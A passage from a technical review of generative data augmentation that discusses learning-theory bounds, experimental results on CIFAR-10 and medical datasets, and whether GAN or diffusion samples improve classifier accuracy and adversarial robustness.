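The other error comes from chance. If a classifier is wrong 20% of the time, its error rate on 200 random images has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. On 1,200 independent images, it would be 1.2 points. As the pathologist adds generated images, the error from chance shrinks, but the possible harm from the generator's mistakes grows.

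### Algorithmic stability

The calculation for chance error assumes that the classifier was fixed in advance, but training chooses a classifier because it fits the training images. Its training error is therefore too low an estimate of its error on new images, and algorithmic stability is one way to bound the difference. A training method is β-stable if replacing any one training example changes the trained classifier's loss on any image by at most β.

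A method that copies the label of the nearest training image is very unstable, because replacing one image can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, then β is 1. A method that only averages its training images is much more stable, because with 200 images each one has a weight of 1/200.

A standard theorem limits the gap between true error and training error to roughly β log m + M/√m for m real images and a loss of at most M. The theorem requires independent images from the real distribution, but GAN samples come from a different distribution and depend on the real images that trained the GAN.

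### Zheng, Wu and Li's bound

Zheng, Wu and Li (2023), in *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation*, extended the theorem to this case. With m real images and αm generated ones, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\begin{aligned}|\text{gap}|\lesssim\;&\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}M\,d_{TV}(P,G)+\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\Big(\frac{M(1+\sqrt{\alpha})}{\sqrt m}+\sqrt{\alpha m}\,\beta\Big)\sqrt{\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\\&+\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\Big(\beta\,(\log m+\alpha\log(\alpha m))+M\,T\log m\Big)\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}\end{aligned}$$

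The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to constant factors", and β is the stability of training on the whole pool. T, the generator's sensitivity, is the largest possible total variation distance between the generated set and the set the generator would have produced if one real image had been different.

A GAN that copies its 200 training photographs is extremely sensitive in this sense. A given photograph has a 1 − (199/200)^1000, or 99.3%, chance of appearing at least once among 1,000 samples. Replacing it would almost certainly change the generated set, so T is 0.993.

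If β shrinks in proportion to the size of the pool, every term except the first, M · d_TV, vanishes as α grows. Drawing more samples can't reduce that first term. Zheng and colleagues conclude that augmentation improves the guaranteed learning rate (how fast the gap shrinks as real images are added) only if d_TV shrinks faster than the larger of β log m and 1/√m.

### What this means for GANs

GANs don't meet that condition in their analysis. They consider two classes, a separate GAN for each, and a deep classifier trained with gradually smaller steps. Without generated images, the guaranteed gap shrinks as

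$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}$$

With enough GAN samples that d_TV is the main remaining term, it shrinks only as

$$\Big(\frac{\log m}{m}\Big)^{1/4}$$

Increasing the number of real images from 200 to 20,000 divides the first expression by 10, from 0.071 to 0.0071, but the second by only 2.7, from 0.40 to 0.15. With plentiful data, this theory gives no reason to expect a GAN to help.

A gain is still possible when m is small, because the rates describe only how the limits shrink. With 200 high-dimensional images and a large network, the stability term can be very large. This term grows with the number of pixels d, while M grows only with √d. Adding unlimited GAN samples removes the stability term and leaves M · d_TV, which may be smaller. Zheng and colleagues call this an improvement "at a constant level" and say its size is hard to write down explicitly.

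Even this result depends on favourable assumptions about GANs. The rate for d_TV assumes that some setting of the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, that training finds the best solution to the GAN game, and that the noise vector has as many dimensions as the image. Most GANs use noise vectors with far fewer dimensions. If such a GAN's samples fill fewer dimensions than real images do, as Odunlami and colleagues expect, real images almost never fall among the images the GAN can produce. In that case, d_TV is 1 and the guaranteed rate no longer applies.

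### The Gaussian simulations

Zheng and colleagues first tested their theory on two Gaussian classes centred at μ and −μ. The classifier estimates μ by averaging the training points, after reversing the sign of those in the second class. The generator estimates each class's mean and the variance in each dimension, then samples from the fitted Gaussians. The researchers tried up to 50 generated points per real point and averaged the gap between training and test error over 1,000 runs.

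In one dimension, with 20 to 500 real points, using no generated data was always best or close to it. With only 10 real points and up to 100 dimensions, the gap grew roughly in proportion to the dimension, and adding generated points greatly reduced it when the dimension was high. Both results match the theory.

But the gap can shrink without the classifier getting any better. Suppose each of two classes has five real points. The generated points have the same class means as the real ones, so training on unlimited generated points gives exactly the same classifier as training on the 10 real points. In 100 dimensions, with the squared-distance loss that Zheng and colleagues use, the expected test loss is 55 either way. The gap closes only because the expected training loss rises from 45 to 55, since the classifier can't fit unlimited points as closely as it fits 10.

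### The CIFAR-10 tests

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 measured test accuracy directly. They added up to a million images generated with cDCGAN (a conditional DCGAN), StyleGAN2-ADA and the diffusion model EDM to the 50,000 real ones. The table gives accuracy with 0, 100,000 and 1,000,000 generated images. "Ordinary" means random crops and flips.

| Generator | Classifier | No ordinary: 0 | 100k | 1M | Ordinary: 0 | 100k | 1M |
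|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDCGAN | ResNet-18 | 85.76 | 86.80 | 86.47 | 94.40 | 93.92 | 92.60 |
| cDCGAN | ResNet-34 | 85.00 | 86.90 | 86.28 | 94.59 | 94.83 | 93.18 |
| cDCGAN | ResNet-50 | 82.85 | 87.49 | 85.20 | 94.69 | 94.43 | 92.63 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | ResNet-18 | 85.76 | 90.22 | 91.38 | 94.40 | 94.68 | 94.12 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | ResNet-34 | 85.00 | 90.24 | 90.91 | 94.59 | 95.05 | 94.21 |
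| StyleGAN2-ADA | ResNet-50 | 82.85 | 90.85 | 91.61 | 94.69 | 94.74 | 94.28 |
| EDM | ResNet-18 | 85.76 | 92.80 | 96.28 | 94.40 | 96.15 | 97.50 |
| EDM | ResNet-34 | 85.00 | 93.42 | 96.44 | 94.59 | 96.47 | 97.51 |
| EDM | ResNet-50 | 82.85 | 93.29 | 96.64 | 94.69 | 96.09 | 97.74 |

Without ordinary augmentation, both GANs raised accuracy, StyleGAN2-ADA by 4 to 9 points. Crops and flips alone raised it more, by 9 to 12 points. When combined with crops and flips, StyleGAN2-ADA added less than half a point at 100,000 images and lowered accuracy at a million. In that setting, cDCGAN lowered accuracy in every case but one, a gain of 0.24 points for ResNet-34, although Zheng and colleagues write that it always did harm.

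They interpret the runs without ordinary augmentation as the small-data case, because the classifiers overfit. But they imitated scarcity by switching off crops and flips without removing any images, and the GANs still trained on all 50,000 photographs. The runs therefore don't test the pathologist's situation, where there are also few images for training the GAN. When Shmelkov and colleagues did remove images and retrain their GAN, its samples lowered accuracy at every dataset size they tested.

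Training length also differed because every classifier made 100 passes through its data. A classifier trained with a million generated images received 21 times as many updates as one trained with none.

EDM, a diffusion model, helped in every case, even with ordinary augmentation. Zheng and colleagues suggest that as training data increases, a diffusion model's samples approach the real data distribution faster than a GAN's do. They didn't prove this, and a better generator at one dataset size doesn't establish a faster rate.

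### From the gap to the excess risk

Kua and Song turned the bound into one on excess risk, which is closer to what the pathologist cares about. A classifier's excess risk is its error rate on real data minus the lowest error rate that any classifier of its kind could reach. They applied Zheng and colleagues' theorem twice, once to the actual training method and once to an imaginary one that ignores its data and always returns the best classifier f*. For n real images, the result is

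$$R_P(\hat f_\alpha)-R_P(f^*)\lesssim\frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,d_{TV}(P,G)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{(1+\alpha)\,n}}+\dots$$

The omitted terms cover the classifier's stability, the generator's sensitivity T and the training error on the pool. Kua and Song don't estimate the stability or sensitivity terms.

Keeping only the two terms shown, and ignoring hidden constants, gives a rough idea of how good a generator must be. At a mixing ratio of 1 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), adding generated images lowers their sum when

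$$d_{TV}(P,G)<\Big(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\log 20}{n}}\approx\frac{0.51}{\sqrt n}$$

The tolerable distance is about 0.072 with 50 real images, 0.036 with the pathologist's 200, 0.023 with 500 and 0.002 with 50,000. Having fewer real images allows a larger distance, but it also gives the generator less to learn from, which makes the limit harder to meet.

Kua and Song's experiments show both effects. They can't compute d_TV for images, but they estimate a lower bound for it using their measure from earlier, the largest gap between a classifier's error rates on real and generated images. For one diffusion model on CIFAR-10, cutting the real images from 45,000 to 9,000 raised this estimate from 0.03 to 0.13, while the tolerable distance rose only from 0.0024 to 0.0053. Part of the increase in d_TV may come from shorter training, since the generator made the same number of passes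 through a smaller dataset.

Both minimums are far above the tolerable distance, yet adding generated images to 9,000 real ones raised the accuracy of all four classifiers. So augmentation can help even when the distance exceeds the threshold.

### Kua and Song's experiments

They retrained every generator on each reduced training set, so the removed images could not influence the generated ones. They tested four generators, none of them a GAN: a variational autoencoder, which produced blurry images, and three that turn noise into images in many steps. They trained four classifiers from scratch: two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and the newer ConvNeXt-V2, and two transformers, ViT and Swin-T. The six datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and two medical collections, one of skin lesions and one of blood cells.

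The table gives average test accuracy on CIFAR-10 over three runs at a mixing ratio of 1. The generated images come from the diffusion model whose distances appear above. The last column gives the accuracy when the same number of transformed real images replaces them. All the classifiers also used random crops and flips.

| Classifier | Real images | Real only | + generated | + transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
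| ResNet-18 | 9,000 | 84.20 | 86.26 | 87.25 |
| ViT | 9,000 | 69.74 | 74.97 | 72.45 |
| Swin-T | 9,000 | 68.63 | 75.71 | 71.46 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 9,000 | 61.04 | 71.01 | 66.85 |
| ResNet-18 | 45,000 | 94.85 | 94.44 | 95.11 |
| ViT | 45,000 | 85.44 | 89.09 | 87.60 |
| Swin-T | 45,000 | 87.67 | 90.51 | 89.73 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 45,000 | 82.52 | 86.76 | 85.77 |

The most accurate classifier gained least from the added samples, which learning theory can explain. No training set can reduce a classifier's error below the minimum for its model class, so the gain is at most the classifier's excess risk, the gap between that minimum and its error when trained on real images alone. With 45,000 real images, ResNet-18 misclassified 5.15% of test images, so it could gain at most 5.15 percentage points. ConvNeXt-V2 could gain up to 17.48 points.

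A classifier's room to improve only limits how much it can gain. On the skin lesions, ResNet-18 was again the most accurate classifier with real images alone, but it gained the most, rising from 78.35% to 82.83% with eight diffusion images per real one. The other classifiers mostly lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, EDM improved Zheng and colleagues' ResNet-18 from a similar starting accuracy, so Kua and Song's weaker generators may explain the small loss in their ResNet-18 better than a lack of room to improve does.

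Classifiers that did badly when trained on real images alone gained the most. On CIFAR-100, adding eight diffusion-generated images per real one raised ConvNeXt-V2's accuracy from 41.92% to 66.41%. But the model also received nine times as many updates, because Kua and Song fixed the number of passes through the data. Transformed real images are a fairer comparison because they add the same number of updates. Kua and Song found that this ordinary augmentation achieved most of the largest gains without a generator.

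### The best mixing ratio

The two-term sum is a poor guide to how many samples to add. Write s for √(log(1/δ)/n) and u for 1/√(1 + α), so that u falls from 1 to 0 as α grows. The sum becomes

$$2\,d_{TV}\,(1-u^2)+s\,u$$

This curve is concave in u, so its lowest point is always at one end, and the best choice is either no generated images or infinitely many. With 200 real images and 95% confidence, infinitely many would be better whenever d_TV is below 0.061.

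Shidani and colleagues found the same all-or-nothing answer in the usual analysis of their regression problem and rejected it because experiments often favour a ratio in between. In their own version, described earlier, the synthetic data pull the trained function towards a fixed function g. As the pull gets stronger, the error follows a U-shaped curve, and the best number of generated examples M for N real ones satisfies

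$$\frac{M^*}{N}\asymp\Big(\frac{D+\sigma^2}{N\,D}\Big)^{\frac{4r}{16r+1}}$$

where ≍ means "proportional to, up to constants". D measures how far g is from the true function, σ² is the variance of the noise in the real labels, and r describes the kind of function the regression prefers. The exponent is always between 2/9 and 1/4, so the best ratio changes slowly. With 16 times as many real examples, it falls by about half. When noise dominates, a generator with a sixteenth of the discrepancy D justifies roughly twice the ratio.

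One experiment tested the U-shape on brain scans, using a network that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions. The network trained on 100 real scans plus images from a diffusion model, at ratios from 0.25 to 8. Validation loss was lowest near a ratio of 2, and stopping the diffusion process early to make the images noisier sharpened the U. But the diffusion model had trained on other scans from the same source, so its images drew on data beyond the 100 real scans.

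Shidani and colleagues' formula predicted a best ratio of 1.958 synthetic images per real one, close to the observed 2. After they rescaled the pixel values to have a variance of 1, the formula gave 0.12. Rescaling doesn't change what the scans contain, so the close match is weak evidence for the formula. Shidani and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is sensitive to scaling and suggest using between one and two synthetic images per real one.

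Other experiments only partly support that advice. When Zheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 with ordinary augmentation, StyleGAN2-ADA's samples helped most at a ratio of 2, the smallest they tried, and did harm at ratios of 10 and above. In Kua and Song's experiments, samples from DDPM, a diffusion model, raised ViT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.44% to 93.31% at a ratio of 8, the largest they tried. At the same ratio, DDPM's samples lowered ViT's accuracy on the skin lesions from 77.64% to 72.62%. The pathologist should choose the ratio by testing several, including zero, on real validation images.

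### Measuring closeness with Wasserstein distance

Total variation doesn't account for how similar two different images are. If no generated leaf image exactly matched a real one, d_TV would be 1, even if each differed from a real image by only one brightness level in one pixel. The Wasserstein distance does account for similarity, because it measures the average distance the generated examples would have to move to turn their distribution into the real one.

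Abeykoon, Muia and Goldstein (2026), in *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation*, used it to analyse conditional GANs for tables of data. If W_y is the Wasserstein distance for class y, π_y is that class's share of the data and L limits how fast the loss can change as the input changes, then for any classifier f

$$|R_{\text{pool}}(f)-R_P(f)|\le\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,L\sum_y\pi_y W_y$$

Here R is the average loss. The limit L is essential, and it excludes a loss that counts errors, because that loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary.

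In experiments on imbalanced datasets, a GAN trained with a Wasserstein objective consistently matched the real data more closely than a standard conditional GAN, but it didn't necessarily give better classifiers, and older oversampling methods often remained competitive. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits how much a given classifier's loss differs between the pool and the real data but doesn't predict whether training on the pool produces a better classifier.

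A small Wasserstein distance isn't enough without a limit like L. Suppose one corner pixel has an even brightness value in every real photograph and an odd one in every generated image. A flexible enough classifier could use that pixel to label every generated leaf correctly and every real leaf wrongly. Odunlami and colleagues' earlier result about such classifiers holds no matter how small the Wasserstein distance is.

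Two guarantees also apply to training on generated images alone. If the generated distribution covers the real one without making any part of it too rare, the guaranteed convergence rate is the same as for training on real images. The second guarantee holds even if the generated distribution covers none of the real one, provided that neither the classifier's output nor the true label probabilities change abruptly between similar images. Its bound on the excess error depends on how often a real image lies too far from the generated ones.

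Nguyen and colleagues' bound depends on how differently the classifier treats real and synthetic samples, and on how much its predictions vary among similar images.

### Why upper bounds can't settle the question

An upper bound limits how bad the result can be, but the actual result may be much better. In the earlier example, the GAN learned the diseased leaves' brownness with half the correct standard deviation, which gives a total variation distance of 0.32 for the diseased class and 0.16 for the whole distribution. At a mixing ratio of 5, the bound allows the error rate to rise by 27 percentage points, while the actual rise for the best rule on the pool is about 0.3 percentage points.

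Comparing two upper bounds can also mislead. If the upper bound on the error falls from 60% to 40% when the pathologist adds generated leaf images, the error itself could still rise from 10% to 15%. Proving that GAN samples must hurt would require a lower bound on the error with augmentation that exceeds the error without it. Zheng and colleagues provide no lower bounds, and they don't show that their upper bound is tight when the training set includes generated data.

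The distance also penalizes every difference from the real data, even a useful one. The earlier generator made only faintly spotted and blemished leaves, which might be what the pathologist needs. Its total variation distance would still be about 0.96, because only 8 of her 200 real leaves look like that. At a mixing ratio of 5, the bound would exceed 100%, so it would rule nothing out.

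## Do GAN samples make classifiers harder to fool with adversarial perturbations?

GAN samples can make a classifier somewhat harder to fool if they are used in adversarial training, which trains the classifier on images altered to fool it. The gains so far have come from GANs trained on 15,000 images or more, and diffusion models have usually helped more. Almost no studies have tested whether a GAN trained on a few hundred images would help.

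### Adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a change an attacker makes to an image to fool a classifier. Most experiments limit the change to ε = 8/255 per pixel value, or eight brightness levels, which a person would hardly notice. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, and if the attacker moves each one in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, the effects add up.

Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that work well even after the attack:

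$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner maximum is the attack on training image x_i, and the outer minimum is the training. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it in steps. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses ten steps on CIFAR-10. Each step moves every pixel by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, then limits each pixel's total change to 8/255. The network then learns from the altered image with its original label. This takes about eleven gradient calculations per update, compared with one in ordinary training.

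Ordinary training gives almost no protection against adversarial perturbations. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) started one experiment with an ordinarily trained network that was 85% accurate on CIFAR-10 but 0% accurate under attack. Adding GAN samples to ordinary training gives the classifier more images to learn from, but doesn't penalise it for changing its answer when pixels change by a few brightness levels, so a gain in ordinary accuracy isn't evidence of adversarial robustness. Researchers who want robustness add the samples to adversarial training, where the attack alters both generated and real images.

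Even adversarial training can move the decision boundary closer to some images. Xu and colleagues looked at correctly classified images within 8/255 of the boundary. A single update computed on those images moved the boundary closer to about 29% of them.

An older approach used the GAN when classifying, not when training. Defense-GAN, for example, tried to remove the perturbation by replacing each input with a similar image that its generator could produce. Attackers who took this step into account broke the defence.

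### Why robustness needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. They considered two Gaussian classes in d dimensions, centred at θ* and −θ*, with noise of standard deviation σ in every dimension. A simple classifier reverses the sign of the second class's examples, averages all the examples to get a weight vector w, and predicts the class from the sign of w · x. An attacker who can change each feature by ε can lower the score of the correct class by

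$$\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

Suppose there are a million features, each centred at 1 or −1, with σ = 15 and ε = 0.25. One training example gives an ordinary accuracy above 99.9% but a robust accuracy of about 0%. With 10 examples the robust accuracy is about 67%, and with 16 it is above 99.9%. The weights learned from one example are mostly noise. On an ordinary input the million small errors largely cancel out, but an attacker can choose the direction of each change so that their effects add up.

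In general, the number of examples this classifier needs for robustness grows in proportion to ε²√d, although one is enough for ordinary accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues also showed that no other method can succeed with far fewer. With few examples, the best estimate z of the class centre stays close to zero, because the data could be mostly noise. If no entry of z exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract z from inputs of the first class and add it to inputs of the second. The two classes then can't be told apart using only the training examples, so any classifier trained on them can only guess.

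In this model, the limit applies to every procedure that builds a classifier from only n real examples, including one that first trains a GAN on them. As with ordinary accuracy, any gain has to come from using the same images better or from good built-in assumptions.

Some data require fewer examples. If every feature is either −1 or 1 and ε is below 1, rounding each feature to the nearer value removes the perturbation, and one example can again be enough. Schmidt and colleagues found that a similar rounding step helped on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, but not on CIFAR-10.

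Even 50,000 photographs, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, can be too few to train a robust classifier. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10. Under attack, it classified almost all the training images correctly, but only 47% of the test images. Without an attack, its test accuracy was about 87%.

### Four generators on CIFAR-10

The fullest comparison of GANs with other generators comes from Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. For their main experiments, they used generators trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They also trained an ordinary classifier on those images, which reached 95.68% accuracy, and used it to label generated images that came without labels. This is called pseudo-labelling. Finally, they trained a robust classifier to minimise

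$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_\delta \ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}\Big[\max_\delta \ell(f(x+\delta),\hat y)\Big]$$

Here ŷ is the generated image's label and λ is the weight on real images. The training set included a million generated images, a mixing ratio of 20, but λ fixes the share of real images in each training batch, so the large number of generated images doesn't reduce it.

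The table gives robust accuracy for WRN-28-10, a network with 36 million parameters. The "Gaussian fit" is a crude generator that estimates only a mean and covariance for each class.

| Generated images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44% |
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE (variational autoencoder) | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
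| DDPM (diffusion) | 3.15 | 60.73% |

Both GANs helped, but less than the diffusion model. StyleGAN2 had a better FID than the diffusion model, but its gain was 3.73 points, about 59% of the diffusion model's 6.29. BigGAN gained only 1.55 points, even though Gowal and colleagues generated five million BigGAN images and kept those that the ordinary classifier scored highest. Ten networks trained without generated images varied with a standard deviation of 0.39 points, so the two largest gains are clearly real. The smaller gains may be slightly overstated, because they come from the best of several values of λ.

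StyleGAN2's images raised the robust classifier's accuracy on unaltered images by up to 3.45 points, compared with 2.05 for the diffusion model's. Choosing a generator by this measure would have favored StyleGAN2, even though its images were less useful for robustness.

The difference was much larger without any real images. A classifier trained only on diffusion images had a robust accuracy of 58.43% on real test images and about 64% on new diffusion images. One trained only on BigGAN images had a robust accuracy of 43.34% on real test images and about 95% on new BigGAN images, which were very easy to classify robustly, probably because they lacked variety.

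Gowal and colleagues reached 66.10% with 100 million diffusion images, a larger network and longer training. The best earlier result was 65.87%, achieved with extra real photographs from outside CIFAR-10.

### Complementarity and coverage

Gowal and colleagues argue that useful samples should resemble new real images without duplicating the training set. To measure this property, which they call complementarity, they took 10,000 training images, 10,000 test images and 10,000 images from each generator. For every generated image, they found the nearest other image in Inception's feature space and recorded whether it came from the training set, the test set or the same generator. A perfect generator's images would have their nearest neighbours in each of the three sets equally often, while if a generator copied its training set, every nearest neighbour would be a training image.

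They also measured coverage by finding each generated image's nearest test image and counting how many different test images this gave. Naeem and colleagues define coverage differently. Real training images cover 52.27% of the test set, so a generator should reach about 52% at best.

| Images | Nearest is a training image | Nearest is a test image | Nearest is from the same generator | Test set covered |
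|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 12.24% |
| VDVAE | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 33.76% |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 39.06% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 48.29% |
| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 49.10% |

Test-set coverage ranks all five generators in the same order as robust accuracy does, while FID ranks them differently. But StyleGAN2 and the diffusion model differ by 2.56 points in robust accuracy despite having very similar coverage and FID.

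Gowal and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2 memorised its training set slightly, because its images were closer to training images than to test images. The difference is only 91 images out of 10,000, which could be due to chance. Coverage is better evidence, because StyleGAN2 covered 50.16% of the training set and 48.29% of the test set.

The neighbour measure may also explain why ordinary augmentation does so little for adversarial robustness. When Gowal and colleagues tested mixup, which blends pairs of training images, the nearest neighbour was a training image for 90.34% of the blended images and a test image for only 3.91%. Earlier attempts to improve adversarial training with augmentation beyond crops and flips had mostly failed, although blanking out random rectangles had nearly matched StyleGAN3 in ordinary training on small datasets.

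### Why blurry images helped

The Gaussian fit produces only coloured blurs, so it's surprising that it helped at all. The gain was only 0.93 points, but it probably wasn't luck, because robust accuracy improved at every share of real images between 50% and 90%.

Gowal and colleagues explain it by asking when training on generated images alone would give the best possible robust classifier. For a network of limited size, it is enough that the labelling classifier is right about every realistic image and that the generated distribution equals the real one. For a network of unlimited size, the distributions can differ. It is enough that the labels are right, that every kind of realistic image has some chance of being generated, and that the generator never produces a slightly altered realistic image that fools the labelling classifier. Under those conditions, a network that made no errors on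 generated images under attack would also make none on real images under attack.

This probably isn't why the blurs helped; they may simply have acted as regularisation. The Gaussian fit varies in only 200 of the 3,072 possible directions, so it cannot produce most realistic images. Even a generator with a tiny chance of producing them might never do so in a million samples.

Accurate labels helped, but diffusion images still raised WRN-28-10's robust accuracy to 58.15% when the classifier that labelled them was only 74.47% accurate. Larger networks also did better with poor generators. In one test, Gowal and colleagues treated BigGAN's images as the real data and trained on a mixture of 99% blurs and 1% BigGAN images from all ten classes. The largest network's robust accuracy was 17.37 points higher than the smallest's.

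### Choosing a generator

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, found less benefit from GANs. They call the generator's distribution a proxy distribution because it stands in for the real one. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CelebA at ε = 8/255 and on ImageNet at ε = 2/255.

| Dataset | No generated images | Best GAN | Diffusion |
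|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.1% | 52.5% (StyleGAN) | 60.6% |
| CelebA | 60.2% | 63.1% (StyleFormer) | 63.4% |
| ImageNet | 28.1% | 28.2% (BigGAN) | 28.4% |

In Sehwag and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, StyleGAN's images lowered robust accuracy but raised ordinary accuracy from 84.9% to 86.0%. Gowal and colleagues had found a clear robustness gain from the same family of GANs. The weight given to real images may explain why the results differ. Sehwag and colleagues set it to 0.4, apparently after tuning it on diffusion images, while Gowal and colleagues found that the best weight depends on the generator. On CelebA, the GAN did almost as well as the diffusion model.

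Sehwag and colleagues also proved when robustness carries over from generated images to real ones. Let Rob(f, P) be the average distance from a real image to the nearest input that the classifier f gets wrong, counting 0 if it already gets the image wrong. If the classes have the same shares in both distributions, then

$$|\text{Rob}(f,G)-\text{Rob}(f,P)|\le\sum_y\pi_yW_y$$

As before, π_y is the share of class y and W_y is the Wasserstein distance between its real and generated images. Unlike Abeykoon and colleagues' bound, this one doesn't need a limit on how fast the loss can change, because moving an image by a distance r changes its distance to the nearest mistake by at most r.

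The bound is probably loose for photographs, because turning a generated leaf image into a real one takes a far larger change than any perturbation an attacker is allowed to use. Like Abeykoon and colleagues' bound, it doesn't show whether augmentation improves the classifier.

Nobody can easily compute the Wasserstein distance from samples of images, so Sehwag and colleagues use a discriminator instead. An ordinary discriminator is no help, because theirs told real images from generated ones with at least 98.3% accuracy for all seven generators they tried. It could rely on trivial clues, such as the odd or even corner pixel in the earlier example. An attacker who can change each pixel by one brightness level removes that clue. They therefore train a discriminator to withstand perturbations of size ε, measure its robust accuracy A(ε), and compute

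$$\text{ARC}=\int_0^\infty\big(A(\epsilon)-\tfrac12\big)\,d\epsilon$$

If small perturbations are enough to make the two sets indistinguishable, A(ε) quickly falls to one half and ARC is small.

To test ARC, they adversarially trained a separate ResNet-18 for each generator, using a million of its images and no real ones. All the generators in the table except DDPM are GANs. DiffBigGAN is BigGAN with Zhao and colleagues' differentiable augmentation.

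| Generator | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5% |
| E2GAN | 11.26 | 1.19 | 39.6% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 4.30 | 1.30 | 33.7% |
| NDA | 12.61 | 1.43 | 33.4% |
| DiffBigGAN | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4% |

ARC ranked all seven generators correctly, while FID ranked StyleGAN first and the least useful generator fourth. The 50,000 real images gave 48.7%, less than the diffusion images but more than any GAN's images.

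Like GAN-train, ARC predicts how well generated images replace real ones, not how much they help when added to real ones. It would also be hard to use with 200 leaf images, because the discriminator would probably memorise them, as a GAN's own discriminator does.

### Why generated images matter more here than in ordinary training

Xing, Song and Cheng, in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, use linear models to explain why pseudo-labelled images help adversarial training much more than ordinary training, even though the labels come from a classifier trained on the same scarce data and so seem to add little information.

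GAN samples don't help in ordinary linear regression. If a fitted model labels unlimited new inputs, a second model fitted to those inputs and labels will be identical to the first.

The best robust model depends on more than the labels. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and feature i has variance s_i². If its best weight in ordinary regression is θ_i, its best weight under attack is

$$\frac{s_i^2}{s_i^2+\kappa}\,\theta_i$$

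where κ > 0 reflects the attack. An attacker can easily imitate the normal variation of a feature that hardly varies, so the robust model gives that feature much less weight. To find these weights one has to know the variances, and unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate those. Xing and colleagues also show that errors in the pseudo-labels do less damage under attack than in ordinary training.

This explains why new unlabelled data helps, but a generator trained on the scarce images doesn't provide any. Xing and colleagues argue that a generator can still help by incorporating a correct assumption about the data. For example, if we know that distant features are almost uncorrelated, we can estimate the covariances more accurately and generate inputs from the improved estimate. Ordinary adversarial training has no obvious way to use that knowledge.

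Even a poor generator can help if one adds few enough of its samples that their systematic error doesn't dominate. In theory, adding more generated samples always helps if their weight is well chosen. These results hold for linear and logistic regression, and the main theorem assumes that the generator is independent of the labelled data. Xing's later paper, *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression*, extends the analysis to two-layer networks.

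### Better diffusion models

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced the older diffusion model with EDM. They trained WRN-28-10 for the same number of updates regardless of how many images they added, so longer training can't explain the gains. "Best" is the robust accuracy at the checkpoint that did best on validation images, and "final" is the accuracy at the end of training.

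| Generated images | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50,000,000 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated images, robust accuracy fell by 9 points after its peak, a decline called robust overfitting. Adding 500,000 generated images eliminated it. Robust overfitting can also make a GAN look more helpful than it is. A million generated images seem to add 18 points over a baseline trained to the end, but stopping that baseline early would have gained half of that without a generator.

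Other augmentation methods did not improve robust accuracy once the training data included generated images. Wang, Pang and colleagues tried five in place of plain crops and flips, and robust accuracy was 0.05 to 0.54 points lower with each.

They also varied image quality by changing the number of steps EDM used to generate each image. Going from 5 steps to 10 improved FID from 35.54 to 2.48 and robust accuracy from 57.78% to 62.81%. Using 20 steps improved FID to 1.82 but raised robust accuracy to only 63.35%. FID was again a good way to detect bad images. But the diffusion images with an FID of 35.54 helped about as much as StyleGAN2 images with an FID of 2.57, although the two experiments used slightly different training settings.

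Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% ordinary accuracy with 50 million images and a larger network. Both figures were higher than those of any earlier model trained without external data, and the robust accuracy was also higher than that of models trained with it.

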